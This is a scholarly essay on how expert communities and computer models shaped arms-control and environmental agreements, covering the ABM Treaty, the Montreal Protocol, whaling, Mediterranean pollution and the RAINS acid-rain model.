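American experts at first overestimated how readily their Soviet counterparts would accept their reasoning. At the 1958 Geneva talks on preventing surprise attack, Western delegates often expected to convince the Soviet side by logical argument, according to Johan Holst, whom Adler cites. In the early 1960s RAND analysts still thought that Soviet military planners had no interest in this technical approach.

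Scientists also had the Pugwash Conferences, unofficial talks between scientists from both sides of the Cold War that began in 1957. In January 1964 the Americans Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann presented a paper on missile defence and the arms race at a Pugwash meeting in India. Rani's *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty* tests the political scientist Matthew Evangelista's history of these contacts claim by claim. The best evidence concerns the head of the Soviet delegation, who was deeply sceptical in January 1964 but more sympathetic later that year, after further informal meetings. Two Americans who met him before and after credited the meetings with the change. The Americans arrived with an argument and won people over to it, and Rani finds no sign that the scientists developed a new policy together.

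Von Hippel names two senior Soviet scientists, Lev Artsimovich and Mikhail Millionshchikov, who then helped persuade their government. The evidence for their influence is the weakest part of the record. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, rejected the case against missile defences when Johnson and McNamara made it to him in June 1967. The Soviet government had accepted limits by 1972, but Rani found very little evidence that scientists appealed directly to its leaders.

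There are indirect signs that the scientists influenced Soviet policy. They had personal and institutional connections to the leadership, and in 1967 Soviet leaders noticed when one of their scientists and a military official disagreed about ABM limits at a conference. Soviet officials also began to use American strategic reasoning, though, as Rani points out, they may have done so only to make negotiation easier. Better records may never turn up. Rubinson's *Pugwash literature review* (2019) lists the conferences' privacy among the obstacles to research.

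### The treaty

The two governments opened formal negotiations, the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), in 1969 and signed two agreements in May 1972. One froze certain kinds of offensive missile for five years. The other, the ABM Treaty, had no end date. It allowed each country to defend two sites, its capital and a field of long-range missiles, and banned defences based at sea, in the air or in space.

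These terms fit the experts' theory well. A missile field holds weapons for retaliation, and defending the capital may help a government survive long enough to order their use. Defences at these sites leave most of the population unprotected. But existing programmes could explain the choice of sites equally well, because the Soviet Union already had a system around Moscow and the United States was building one at a missile field in North Dakota. The ban on nationwide defence is therefore stronger evidence for the theory than the two exceptions.

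American leaders had not simply accepted the theory either. The National Security Archive's *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972* shows that President Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger first wanted a limited defence against accidental or small attacks, including from China. In 1970 American negotiators offered to limit ABMs to the two capitals. Kissinger apparently expected the Soviets to refuse, but they accepted, and later bargaining produced the final terms. Unlike the experts in Haas's sequence, the American arms control experts did much of their work by helping ABM opponents in Congress, who then restricted what the president could build.

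### Rival explanations

The balance of power offers a simpler explanation. By about 1970 the Soviet Union had roughly caught up with the United States in long-range missiles, so it could accept limits without making itself permanently weaker. Adler himself lists Soviet motives that had little to do with American theory. Soviet leaders thought the Americans were ahead in technology, expected missiles with several warheads, and wanted to secure parity, improve relations and save money. CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023), a study of nuclear cooperation between great powers, finds that such cooperation is more likely to develop and last when cheating is hard to hide. Cheating on ABM limits was hard to hide because the systems needed enormous radars that satellites could photograph.

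Adler replies that power explains the chance of a deal better than its content. Parity would have been just as compatible with a treaty that cut missiles and left defences alone, yet the 1972 agreements put the stricter and more lasting limits on defences. This is a good reply to an explanation based on parity alone, but it is less convincing once cost and feasibility are considered, because governments most readily give up what they expect to fail. Rani thinks two possibilities are about equally likely. If Soviet technical advisers had all lost faith in missile defence, the leaders would have agreed without hearing any argument about stability. If some advisers were still optimistic, the scientists' warnings were crucial. So even on a sympathetic assessment, the chance that the scientists changed the outcome is about one in two, and researchers chose this case partly because it looked like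 a success.

Public protest also helps explain the American side. When the army began planning Sentinel sites near large cities, residents of Boston, Seattle and elsewhere objected to having nuclear-armed interceptors nearby. In 1969 Nixon replaced Sentinel with Safeguard, which used the same equipment mainly to defend missile silos. Influential scientists supported the opposition in Congress, the National Security Archive reports, and Congress would pay for only a few sites.

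In *Domestic Sources of Preferences for Arms Cooperation*, Knopf (1998) tested the effect of protest statistically across the Cold War and found that it was a significant source of US decisions to seek strategic arms control. His later summary of this research, *Activism and the Prevention of Nuclear War* (2018), concluded that protesters could put arms control on the agenda but had little influence over the details once serious negotiations began. That would leave the details to experts and negotiators. But the influence of experts is hard to separate from that of protesters in the ABM case, because scientists also spoke at public meetings and testified against ABM systems, and protest gave officials a reason to listen to them.

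Soviet domestic politics may help explain how a few scientists could influence arms policy. Evangelista argues in *Unarmed Forces* that transnational groups at times played a crucial role because they supplied information and ideas to a closed society. A handful of leaders made Soviet arms policy. Most people could not reach them, but anyone who persuaded them faced little further opposition. With so few people deciding, it is also possible that Leonid Brezhnev, the party leader, and Kosygin simply wanted an agreement with Washington and accepted the one that required them to give up the least.

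### How long the influence lasted

In 1974 the two countries reduced the allowance to one site each. The United States completed its North Dakota site in 1975 and shut it down within months. The argument against defences persisted after the original negotiators had left. When President Reagan proposed a space-based shield in 1983, Soviet scientists recommended cheap countermeasures rather than a Soviet shield, as Physics Today's *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War* recounts. Evangelista (1995), in *The paradox of state strength*, argues that the wider network had considerable success in shaping Soviet policy in that decade. He argues that after 1989 a more open political system made it easier for such groups to be heard but harder for them to achieve results. The master's thesis *Hard Problems, Soft Answers* describes a similar decline in the 1990s, when Russian scientists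 lost resources and bureaucratic interests deepened divisions in the network.

The United States withdrew from the treaty in 2002, after 30 years. President George W. Bush said that it belonged to the Cold War and prevented the country from defending itself against terrorists and smaller hostile states. The theory had concerned two large arsenals and applied less to a country with five missiles. In January 2025 President Trump went further and ordered work on a missile shield for the whole country, which the treaty was meant to prevent.

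Limits on offensive weapons outlasted the ABM Treaty. The last, New START, expired in February 2026 and left the United States and Russia without a bilateral limit on strategic arms for the first time in decades, as Lewis and Stein (2026) discuss in *(Just Like) New START is Over*. Russia had offered to keep the limits in place, but the United States wanted a better agreement that included China, according to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026). DeCamp (2026) reported in *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’* that the Kremlin was still complaining in late September that talks should have begun "yesterday".

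On November 19, 2026, Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen and reaffirmed that a nuclear war cannot be won and must not be fought. They promised dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but an analyst told Cole (2026), in *Winners and Losers From Trump, Xi and Putin’s Summit*, that China had avoided committing to three-way nuclear negotiations. The three leaders share the arms controllers' 1960 view that a nuclear war cannot be won, but no treaty now limits their countries' strategic weapons.

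## Case studies of the Mediterranean, ozone and whaling agreements

Both governments that signed the ABM Treaty had arms control experts, so Adler could not compare them with a government that had none. Environmental agreements have many more parties, and some governments take up experts' ideas earlier or go further than others. The agreements on Mediterranean pollution and the ozone layer are among the best-known successes claimed for epistemic communities. On whaling, governments consulted scientists for decades but repeatedly did not follow their advice.

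### The Mediterranean

In 1975 the countries around the Mediterranean adopted an action plan against pollution, with the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) as organiser. They included Greece and Turkey, and Israel and several Arab states. The first treaties under the plan, signed in 1976, covered dumping from ships and emergencies such as oil spills. In 1980 the governments added a protocol on pollution from land. This was a much bigger commitment because rules for rivers and sewage outfalls fall on a country's own towns, farms and factories, while rules for tankers fall mainly on shipping companies.

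*Do Regimes Matter?* (Haas, 1989) credits much of this widening to a group of ecologists who worked at UNEP and in some of the region's governments. They treated the sea as a single system that took in sewage, industrial waste and farm chemicals as well as oil. On that view, a plan that covered only ships would miss most of the problem. The ecologists influenced governments by adding options, unlike the engineer who steered the transport minister by leaving some out.

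The ecologists also needed allies. Many of the region's marine scientists shared some of their causal beliefs but not their whole outlook, and Haas counts these scientists as partners rather than members. Adler and Haas say the ecologists' programme was rich enough for other groups to gain by supporting it. A chemist who measured metals and a biologist who studied sewage could each find a project in it. This fits the negotiation scholar James Sebenius's argument, which Dunlop summarises, that an expert community may use bargaining to turn its "natural coalition" of believers into a "winning coalition".

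Although the plan was weak, it then strengthened the experts. Governments that had promised to monitor pollution needed people who could do it, and UNEP helped to equip and train their laboratories. Some of these scientists and officials went on to advise or run the new environmental agencies, and they used those posts to argue for stricter national controls and to get a stronger treaty. An account that began in 1980 would miss that the experts partly owed their influence to the 1975 plan.

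Haas's best evidence comes from comparing countries. Governments generally supported the plan more strongly and tightened their own pollution controls further where the ecologists had established themselves in the administration. Algeria's government, for example, at first suspected that pollution control would hold back its industry, but became more supportive as environmental specialists gained influence. All these countries shared the same sea and treaty over the same years, so those factors cannot explain why some did more than others.

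But governments also choose whom to appoint. One that already cared about pollution would be more likely to hire ecologists and to tighten its controls, even if the ecologists changed nobody's mind. Environmental agencies were also spreading worldwide. Haas reports that 118 countries, most of them without a Mediterranean coast, set up agencies for the environment and natural resources between 1972 and 1982. Money is another possible cause. In a later survey of pollution agreements, Haas describes a bargain that treated environmental protection and economic development as compatible, provided richer countries paid for much of the poorer ones' pollution control.

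The order of events within each country helps with this problem. If controls tightened only after ecologists took up their posts, and loosened when the ecologists lost those posts, a government's existing concern about pollution would be less likely to explain the controls. Algeria's change of position is useful evidence because its government was sceptical at first. But Algeria is only one country, and its government was also learning about its own pollution from other sources at the time.

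### From a chemical hypothesis to the Montreal Protocol

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are gases that manufacturers once used in spray cans, refrigerators and foam. In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs threatened the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. CFCs hardly react with anything near the ground, so they drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine. Each chlorine atom can destroy many ozone molecules because it comes out of the reaction unchanged.

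The inventor James Lovelock had already detected CFCs in the atmosphere with an instrument he had designed. He assumed they were harmless and saw them as a convenient way to test the instrument, according to Haas's *Banning Chlorofluorocarbons* (1992). CFCs became a policy problem only when Molina and Rowland connected them to ozone, and even their paper received little publicity until they presented it at a large chemistry conference that September.

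The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978. The European Community limited its CFC production capacity in 1980 and asked for a cut in sprays. When international talks began, the United States, Canada and the Nordic countries proposed a worldwide ban on sprays, and the European Community proposed a worldwide cap on capacity, so each side was asking the rest of the world to adopt the policy it already had. In March 1985 the two sides settled for the Vienna Convention, which promised research and cooperation but no cuts.

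Two months later Joseph Farman and colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that ozone over Antarctica was falling sharply each spring. Negotiations on cuts began in December 1986, and in September 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which committed industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the 1990s. The United States had at first asked for nearly complete elimination. Governments settled on one half by bargaining, since no atmospheric modelling had identified it as the right figure.

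Haas attributes the timing and strictness of these controls partly to an epistemic community of atmospheric scientists and concerned policymakers. Its members collected the evidence, took it to governments and CFC manufacturers, and helped both write their policies. They sometimes persuaded individuals and sometimes took control of the channels through which decisions passed. In 1987 UNEP, under its director Mostafa Tolba, brought modellers together to compare their forecasts for various levels of control, so delegates had a common set of numbers to argue over. Haas thinks the community's most important success was influencing the United States and DuPont, the largest CFC producer. Once those two changed their positions, the situation changed for other governments and companies, even those that no scientist had persuaded.

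His evidence includes more than 35 interviews, mostly with people close to the events, and files from UNEP and the US State Department. The files are useful because officials wrote them before they knew how the negotiations would end. People interviewed between 1988 and 1990 already knew the treaty was a success, and had some reason to remember themselves as having helped. The interviews also show how divided the two sides felt. A scientist at a campaigning organisation described the opponents of regulation as "Martians … with a different standard of values".

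### Consensus or framing

Governments signed the Montreal Protocol before scientists had settled what was causing the Antarctic ozone hole. Research aircraft flew into the hole in August and September 1987, as the negotiations were finishing. In October, after the signing, the Harvard scientist Michael McElroy told Congress that there was "no longer reason to doubt" that industrial gases were largely responsible. Models had not predicted the hole, and negotiators had agreed to leave it out of their calculations.

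In *Ozone Discourses* (1994), Karen Litfin concludes that agreement among scientists cannot by itself explain the ozone treaty. She gives a larger role to "knowledge brokers", who translated the science into terms officials could use. Many of them worked in government agencies and had not produced the research. They chose which findings to present and how to frame them, and people on both sides of the negotiations could draw on the same scientific assessments.

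The experts could choose what period to consider. Litfin argues that they brought a view spanning generations to officials used to thinking in the short term. Haas's notes on the models suggest how much this could matter. The models covered 100 years, and scenarios in which CFC emissions grew by 2.5% a year gave public health effects 90% greater than scenarios with growth of 1.2%. After ten years at those rates, emissions would be 28% or 13% higher, and neither increase sounds like an emergency. After a century, they would be almost 12 times or about 3 times as large.

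Brokers could also choose what to measure. Around the time of the treaty and in the years after it, discussion moved from predicted ozone loss, which depended on complicated models, towards the amount of chlorine in the stratosphere. To take invented numbers, suppose the atmosphere holds 100 units of a CFC, industry adds 6 a year, and 1% breaks down each year. If emissions were frozen, 6 units would still go in each year while only 1 came out at first, so the total would keep rising towards 600, even though a freeze sounds like a way to stop the problem from getting worse. Halving emissions would still let the total triple. To hold it at 100, industry would have to cut emissions by five-sixths. These figures are compatible with proposing a freeze, but an official who has seen the calculation will find a freeze much harder to defend.

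Haas has a good reply, because his community included policymakers from the start. *The epistemic community for the protection of the ozone layer*, a chart based on his study, lists Molina, Rowland, McElroy and Farman alongside John Negroponte and Richard Benedick of the US State Department. Many of Litfin's brokers could count as members, and translating science for officials is part of what Haas means by interpretation. He can also point out that the brokers had limited freedom. They could present the chemistry in several ways, but their presentation would have achieved much less if most atmospheric scientists had thought chlorine did not deplete ozone.

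The reply works better for the chemistry than for the policy. Scientists who agreed that chlorine destroys ozone could still disagree about whether to freeze CFCs, halve them or ban them, and the choice of period and measure mattered most in choosing among these policies. Climate negotiations suggest that consensus is not sufficient either. *The role of expertise in governance processes* examines the ozone and climate cases together because both required states to cooperate under uncertainty. Governments organised scientific assessment of climate change on a far larger scale than they had for ozone, yet the Kyoto Protocol of 1997 achieved much less than the Montreal Protocol.

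### DuPont's interests

Fossil fuels are used throughout the economy, whereas a few chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs and could hope to sell the replacements. Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, argues that ozone depletion was better suited to a technological solution than many environmental problems, which gave companies a central role. He accepts that regulation pushed them to innovate, but objects to accounts in which states set standards and companies simply adapt, because the companies knew what the alternatives were and how soon they could make them.

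DuPont publicly backed international limits on CFCs in 1986, and it had several commercial reasons to do so. Substitutes cost more, so few customers would buy them until governments restricted CFCs. The company also faced possible new controls in the United States, and an international treaty would bind its European competitors too. Senators had introduced bills that threatened unilateral American action, and Benedick told Congress in 1987 that the bills had helped him negotiate a strong treaty.

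A later dispute under the same protocol supports this explanation. Methyl bromide, which farmers use to kill pests in soil, also destroys ozone. Governments agreed to phase it out, but American growers of strawberries and other crops said they had no adequate substitute, and the United States obtained large exemptions after the 2005 deadline. The treaty and its system of expert assessment were in place in both cases. The comparison is imperfect because experts disagreed more about how well the alternatives to methyl bromide worked.

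Haas can answer that DuPont's interests depended on the science. Without Molina and Rowland's hypothesis, the company would have faced no threat of regulation and had no reason to replace a profitable product. He also notes that corporate atmospheric scientists kept to their scientific beliefs when these conflicted with their company's immediate economic needs. These explanations are largely compatible. Research explains why governments considered controls at all, while the companies' position helps explain why governments could agree on strict ones so quickly. *Interests, Power, Knowledge* (Hasenclever, Mayer and Rittberger, 1996) discusses all three factors as explanations of international agreements, and all three seem necessary to explain the ozone treaty.

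British scientists had discovered the ozone hole, but their evidence was not enough to make Britain an early supporter of CFC cuts. Britain had a large CFC producer and was one of the most reluctant governments in the European Community. Three countries at a time drafted the Community's position, and by the Montreal meeting Britain was no longer one of them. Haas observes that the drafting group could then support stricter controls, although Britain could still block them in the full committee. The British government published reports from its own scientific review group in 1987 and 1988, and Margaret Thatcher took up the issue publicly in 1988. By then DuPont had announced that it would stop making CFCs, so it is hard to say how much of the change in Britain's position was due to the scientists.

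### Whaling

M. J. Peterson's *Whalers, Cetologists, Environmentalists, and the International Management of Whaling*, also in the 1992 special issue of *International Organization*, examined three groups that competed to define the problem. Whaling industry managers wanted whales to catch, cetologists (scientists who study whales) wanted to manage each population so that it would last, and environmentalists increasingly wanted to end whaling. Haas uses the case to illustrate how an epistemic community differs from an economic interest group and from a campaigning movement.

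Governments set up the International Whaling Commission under a 1946 treaty and gave it a scientific committee. The commission set a single Antarctic quota in "blue whale units", a measure that governments already had and that suited the industry. One blue whale counted the same as two fin whales, two and a half humpbacks or six sei whales, which roughly reflected how much oil each species yielded. A fleet with a quota of 100 units could take 100 blue whales or 600 sei whales, and nothing in the quota protected the most threatened species. Crews had a strong incentive to shoot any blue whale they found, because it earned as much as six sei whales for less work.

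Through the 1950s many of the committee's scientists warned that catches were too high. A Dutch member, E. J. Slijper, disputed the evidence that whale stocks were declining, and whaling countries could cite the disagreement as a reason not to cut catches. Any member state could also exempt itself from a decision by lodging an objection, so the commission hesitated to offend the countries with large fleets.

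In 1960 the International Whaling Commission asked three specialists in population dynamics for an independent assessment and promised to bring catches into line with their findings by 1964. They advised ending the hunt for blue and humpback whales and sharply reducing the catch of fin whales. The commission protected the rarest species but set the next overall quota far too high, and the fleets could not find enough whales to fill it. Much deeper cuts followed from 1965. By then several companies had left the Antarctic or were about to, so they had less reason to resist the advice.

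The cetologists had more influence for about a decade, and in the mid-1970s the commission adopted a version of their approach, with separate limits for separate stocks. Environmentalists were arguing for a complete halt, but the scientific committee did not think the evidence justified one for every stock, because some could probably support a catch. New countries with no whaling industry joined the commission, and in 1982 it voted to suspend all commercial whaling from the 1985–86 season. The scientists then developed a cautious new method for calculating catches. When the commission declined to adopt it in 1993, the committee's chairman, Philip Hammond, resigned.

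The environmentalists had reasons to distrust the numbers. Estimates of whale populations had been wrong before, and it later emerged that Soviet fleets had secretly killed far more whales than they reported. Even careful calculations by cetologists were based on false data if they used the official figures. Many people also object to killing whales even if the population can sustain it, and estimating a safe catch does not resolve that objection.

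### When experts fail to steer

The whaling scientists failed despite having expertise, official standing and regular access to decision-makers, so those three things are not enough for influence. Haas's theory offers one reason. It holds that experts matter when officials are unsure what their interests are, but whaling companies in the 1950s knew that they wanted a return on expensive ships. They were unsure how many whales there were, which helped them justify waiting. In the 1980s the disagreement was largely about values, so better causal knowledge would not have resolved it.

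The British and American economists who planned the postwar settlement during the Second World War had mixed success. Haas treats John Ikenberry's study of them, *A World Economy Restored*, as a case showing the limits of expert influence. They faced a political deadlock on trade because the US State Department wanted open markets, while many British politicians wanted to keep trade preferences within the British Empire. The economists had more freedom on monetary questions. John Maynard Keynes in Britain and Harry Dexter White in the United States both wanted stable exchange rates without sacrificing employment at home, and few voters or interest groups had strong views on how to arrange this. Discussion moved towards monetary questions, and governments reached agreement at Bretton Woods in 1944.

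The economists Ikenberry studied influenced the postwar settlement, partly by changing which subject governments negotiated first. But they could do little about trade as long as powerful groups knew what they stood to lose. Even on monetary issues, the International Monetary Fund was closer to the American plan than to Keynes's, and the United States was the country with money to lend.

| Case | What officials already wanted | Who had the power to act on the advice | Outcome |
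|---|---|---|---|
| Mediterranean land pollution | Often unclear | Governments with ecologists in their administrations | Wider treaty, uneven national action |
| CFCs | Divided within and between countries | The United States and DuPont | Deep cuts |
| Whaling to the mid-1960s | High catches | Whaling states that mostly resisted | Cuts came late |
| Whaling in 1982 | An end to whaling, for a majority | A majority that wanted more than the scientists advised | Suspension of all commercial whaling |
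| Postwar trade | Opposing policies | Britain and the United States, in deadlock | Little progress by experts |
| Postwar money | Stability, with the details open | The United States above all | Agreement at Bretton Woods |

In these cases, experts did best when officials had not made up their minds and someone powerful was willing to act. Agreement among experts also seems to help, since rival experts let officials choose between advisers. Dunlop cites research by Jeremy Youde on South Africa, where a "counter-epistemic community" offered a fundamentally different account of AIDS and a radically different policy. In her own work on livestock growth hormones, experts in the European Union and the United States interpreted the same evidence differently, and governments used those experts to justify opposite policies. Six cases are too few to show which of these conditions is necessary, especially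 when several occur together.

### Advice as political cover

The hormone disputes could also mean that governments chose their policy before they chose their experts. Haas acknowledges that the contributors to the 1992 issue started from two views of officials. In the first, officials look for information and defer to people who can give credible advice, while in the second, they defer only to advice that helps them pursue ends they already have. In the second case, experts may only work out the details and help build support. Officials may also cite uncertain figures to justify waiting until someone else is responsible.

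To tell whether experts influenced officials or just gave them cover for decisions they already favored, researchers need cases in which the two groups initially disagreed. The whaling commission ignored much of the advice that would have cost its members money, and accepted more of it once whaling was largely unprofitable. This suggests that the advice served more as cover than as persuasion, and that officials can cite experts without following their advice.

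The American position on ozone is better evidence of scientists' influence, because President Reagan's administration came to office wanting less regulation. In May 1987, newspapers reported that the interior secretary, Donald Hodel, favoured hats, sunglasses and sunscreen over tighter limits on CFCs. The administration nevertheless backed a strong treaty. Congress and DuPont were pushing in the same direction by then, so the scientists deserve only part of the credit, but they clearly did more than justify a decision that everyone had already made.

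### How cases were chosen and what comparisons can add

Researchers have reason to study cases in which experts seem to have succeeded, since those are the cases that need explaining. This can make expert influence look much more common than it is. Suppose expert communities are active on 60 of 100 international problems.

| | Strong agreement | Weak agreement or none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts active | 12 | 48 | 60 |
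| No experts active | 8 | 32 | 40 |

In this invented example, the chance of a strong agreement is 20% with or without experts, so the experts make no difference. But a researcher who looked for treaties with active experts would find 12, and could write a detailed and accurate account of how scientists campaigned for each. The researcher would have to look at the other three groups to see that the campaigns had not raised the rate.

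The 1992 issue did better than that, because it included whaling and Ikenberry's economists. Haas also cites outside research with discouraging results. Scientists had at best a slight and temporary influence on American regulation, and governments were no more willing to give up autonomy in technical cooperation than in security matters. Counting treaties can also understate experts' influence. On international commodity agreements, experts came to agree that cooperation would bring no joint gains, and the efforts to cooperate collapsed.

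Deciding who belongs to a community after the outcome is known creates another problem. Benedick was the chief American negotiator at Montreal. If he counts as a member because he shared the scientists' beliefs and worked for strict controls, then the claim that the community influenced American policy is nearly true by definition. The claim would be stronger if researchers had drawn up the membership list from documents written before Benedick took up the issue, and then asked whether the people on it had changed his mind. Haas recommends something close to this. He suggests identifying members' beliefs from early publications, testimony and interviews, and, where experts use models, checking whether they rely on the same key variables and equations.

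He also recommends comparing countries and organisations where a community was active with others where it was not, and looking at policy before, during and after its activity. His Mediterranean study comes closest to this design. Comparisons between chemicals under the ozone treaty, or between money and trade after the war, hold other things constant, but in each the experts' involvement still varied along with something else, such as the availability of substitutes or the strength of organised opposition. The studies give good evidence that experts changed what governments discussed and helped write the rules that governments adopted, but much less evidence of how often those rules would have been weaker without the experts.

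More cases would help with that, and so would comparing them. Cross found that few researchers had made such comparisons. According to Frantzi's *International Environmental Regime Effectiveness*, governments have signed more than 60 multilateral environmental treaties since 1972. A researcher could draw a sample from those, add problems on which governments never reached a treaty, and check for active experts only after fixing the sample.

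## Historical records of computer models shaping negotiations

Unlike the ecologists, atmospheric chemists and whale scientists, who all wanted something from governments, a computer model has no aims of its own. The people who build, fund and quote it usually do. Its structure also limits what negotiators can learn from it, because its builders decided in advance which options it compares and what counts as a good result. Such models have figured in talks on seabed mining, acid rain and climate change. Using the records, we can partly distinguish the effect of a model's structure from the effect of those people's aims.

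### A model of a mine that did not exist

In the 1970s, delegates to a United Nations conference were negotiating a treaty on the law of the sea. One dispute was over how much companies should pay an international authority for the right to mine nodules on the deep ocean floor, which contain nickel, copper, cobalt and manganese. Nobody had run a commercial mine there, so the delegates didn't know what one would earn when they argued over how much companies could afford to pay.

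In 1978 a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), led by J. D. Nyhart, published a cost model of a hypothetical mine. It calculated the return on investment from a company's spending on exploration, ships and processing and its sales of metal. A user could change a fee and see how it affected the return.

*Getting to Yes* (1981), Roger Fisher and William Ury's negotiation handbook, gives the best-known version of what followed. India, speaking for developing countries, wanted companies to pay an initial fee of $60 million for each site. The United States wanted none. The Indian delegate learned from the model that such a fee, due about five years before the mine earned anything, would make mining almost impossible. The Americans, who had relied mostly on figures from mining companies, learned that a mine could afford some initial fee, and both sides changed their positions.

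Paying a fee early costs a company more than paying the same fee later. If the company needs a 15% annual return on its capital, $60 million paid five years before the first sale costs it as much as $121 million paid on the day sales begin. The authority could therefore collect more by waiting, without leaving the company worse off, but a delegate who considers only the size of the fee will miss this option.

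The 1982 treaty reflected this reasoning. A company could pay a charge on production alone, or a lower charge plus a share of its profits. The share rose from 35% to as much as 70% with the mine's return on investment, which was also the model's main output.

*The computer as mediator* (Sebenius, 1981) examines this case and three others. It argues that a model that looks independent and credible can help define the agenda and identify possible joint gains, and that it lets delegates be "convinced" without conceding anything to an opponent. But a delegate who had already decided to give way would also have had good reason to credit the model, so a public change of mind doesn't prove that the model caused it. Sebenius was also involved in the events he describes. During the talks, he and Lance Antrim, one of the model's builders, wrote an analysis of a Norwegian proposal on fees.

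The American government had supported the MIT work through its Sea Grant research programme, which gave other delegations a reason to distrust it. But the results also undercut the American position, which a model built to serve that position would probably not have done. This is some evidence that the calculations themselves influenced the negotiations.

The model could not settle whether companies should mine the seabed, or how much poorer countries deserved from it. Because it covered one mine's cash flow, it also could not show much about how seabed metal would affect countries that mined the same metals on land. Sebenius warned that a model may prove irrelevant where basic values clash, and this is roughly what happened. The delegates reached what the publisher of Sebenius (1984), *Negotiating the Law of the Sea*, calls a sophisticated agreement on mining finance, but the United States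 rejected the results. The U.S. Comptroller General's report *Impediments To U.S. Involvement In Deep Ocean Mining Can Be Overcome* described strong opposition from the mining industry and others to many of the draft treaty's mining provisions. In 1994 governments dropped most of the fee schedule.

The question of payments arose again when the International Seabed Authority, which the treaty created, hired another MIT group to work out how different payment systems would affect both the Authority and mining contractors (MIT Materials Systems Laboratory, *Development of an Economic Model*, 2022). This time there were rival models. The laboratory compared four models, including its own, but had to judge a German government model from a report and written answers because it had no access to the model itself.

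### Critical loads and the cheapest cuts

Acid rain forms when sulphur dioxide and other gases dissolve in cloud droplets. Wind carries it across borders, so coal burned in one country can kill fish in another. In 1985, 21 countries agreed to cut their sulphur emissions by at least 30% from 1980 levels. They set the same target for every country without an integrated model, according to *Use of the RAINS model in acid rain negotiations in Europe*.

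An equal percentage takes no account of where the sulphur lands. Limestone soils neutralise acid, while granite soils do not. Scientists therefore estimated critical loads. A critical load is the amount of acid an ecosystem can take each year without long-term damage (Hordijk and Amann, 2007, *How Science and Policy Combined to Combat Air Pollution Problems*).

The Regional Acidification Information and Simulation model, RAINS, linked these limits to the cost of meeting them. Researchers at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA) in Austria began building it in 1983. It estimated each country's emissions from its projected energy use, and used weather data to calculate what share of them would fall on each square of a map of Europe. It also listed the cost of control measures in each country, such as low-sulphur fuel and equipment that cleans chimney gases. A user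 set a limit on the acid falling on each square, and the program found the cheapest way to meet every limit by combining controls across all countries.

Governments could not meet every critical load, so negotiators used a rule called gap closure, which reduces the gap between the acid a square receives and its critical load by a set fraction. *Modelling Transboundary Air Pollution* (Førsund, 1999) gives the formula. If a square receives *d* units of acid and its critical load is *CL*, closing a fraction *x* of the gap gives a new limit of *x* × *CL* + (1 − *x*) × *d*. For a square that receives 100 units and can tolerate 40, closing 60% of the gap gives a limit of 64.

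In an invented example, sulphur from two countries, North and South, falls on that square. North emits 100,000 tonnes, of which 60% lands there, and can cut emissions for €300 a tonne. South emits 200,000 tonnes, of which 20% lands there, and can cut emissions for €200 a tonne. Each thousand tonnes that lands counts as one unit, so the total is 100 units. It has to fall by 36.

| Plan | North cuts (tonnes) | South cuts (tonnes) | Total cost |
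|---|---|---|---|
| Equal 36% cuts | 36,000 | 72,000 | €25.2 million |
| Cheapest plan using filters | 60,000 | 0 | €18 million |
| Cheapest plan if South can also replace coal with gas | 27,000 | 100,000 | €13 million |

South's cuts are cheaper per tonne, but so little of its sulphur reaches the square that North's cuts achieve more per euro. The cheapest plan using filters therefore saves €7.2 million, and North pays for all of it. The last row assumes that South can also cut up to 100,000 tonnes by switching to gas, at €50 a tonne. The measurements and the optimisation are unchanged, but most of the cuts move from North to South. Leaving out an option can therefore change who has to act as well as what the plan costs.

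### From a computer run to national targets

At first, RAINS could only estimate the effects of an existing plan. *The RAINS model* (Amann, Cofala and colleagues, 2004) reports that negotiators became interested after the developers added optimisation. Delegates could never have tried every combination of controls across dozens of countries by hand. Now they could leave the technical differences between countries to the program and argue about how ambitious to be. Amann and colleagues describe the attitude as "Let's put the facts on the table, we will fight about politics later."

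A working group of negotiators would ask for a set of model runs, study the results and ask for more. In 1992 they requested a range of sulphur scenarios. One of these cut the share of ecosystems receiving more than their critical load from 30% in 1990 to 7%. Hordijk and Amann report that this scenario, with minor changes, became the basis of the Second Sulphur Protocol, which governments signed in Oslo in 1994. The final run aimed to close 60% of the gap, and most countries accepted its reductions as their national obligations.

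We have a fairly good idea of what the negotiators would have done without RAINS. The 1985 agreement had used a flat percentage, and Hordijk and Amann say negotiators had been set on another flat cut, of 60%. If that is right, the model helped to replace equal cuts with unequal ones. But both men led work on RAINS, and the countries had accepted critical loads as a basis for future agreements before the model became central to the talks. Critical loads already implied unequal cuts, and the model's optimisation supplied the actual numbers.

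Hordijk and Amann also credit the change with saving several billion euros a year. Some of that saving may come from a looser goal. From the same starting level, closing 60% of the gap always permits more acid at a site than cutting all the emissions that reach it by 60%, according to Førsund's formula. In the example above, the flat cut would bring the square down to 40, its critical load, while closing 60% of the gap would bring it only to 64.

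### What RAINS left out

The developers left large changes in the energy system, such as using less energy or replacing coal with gas, out of the model. In Førsund's terms, countries in the model could clean up their emissions but could not change their output. Amann and colleagues explain that environmental policy could not directly control energy systems, and that including everything would have made the model slow and hard to follow. These reasons are sensible, but the exclusion still skewed the model towards equipment that removes pollution after a country has decided how much fuel to burn.

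The omission was probably large. Later studies linked RAINS to an energy model and found that energy systems that complied with the Kyoto climate agreement would cut the cost of meeting later European pollution limits by up to 40%. IVL, a Swedish environmental research institute, compared RAINS with a Swedish plan to cut nitrogen oxides in which "non-technical" measures supplied 24% of the reduction. Neither figure concerns the 1994 protocol, but both suggest that including options missing from the model's list could have changed the targets.

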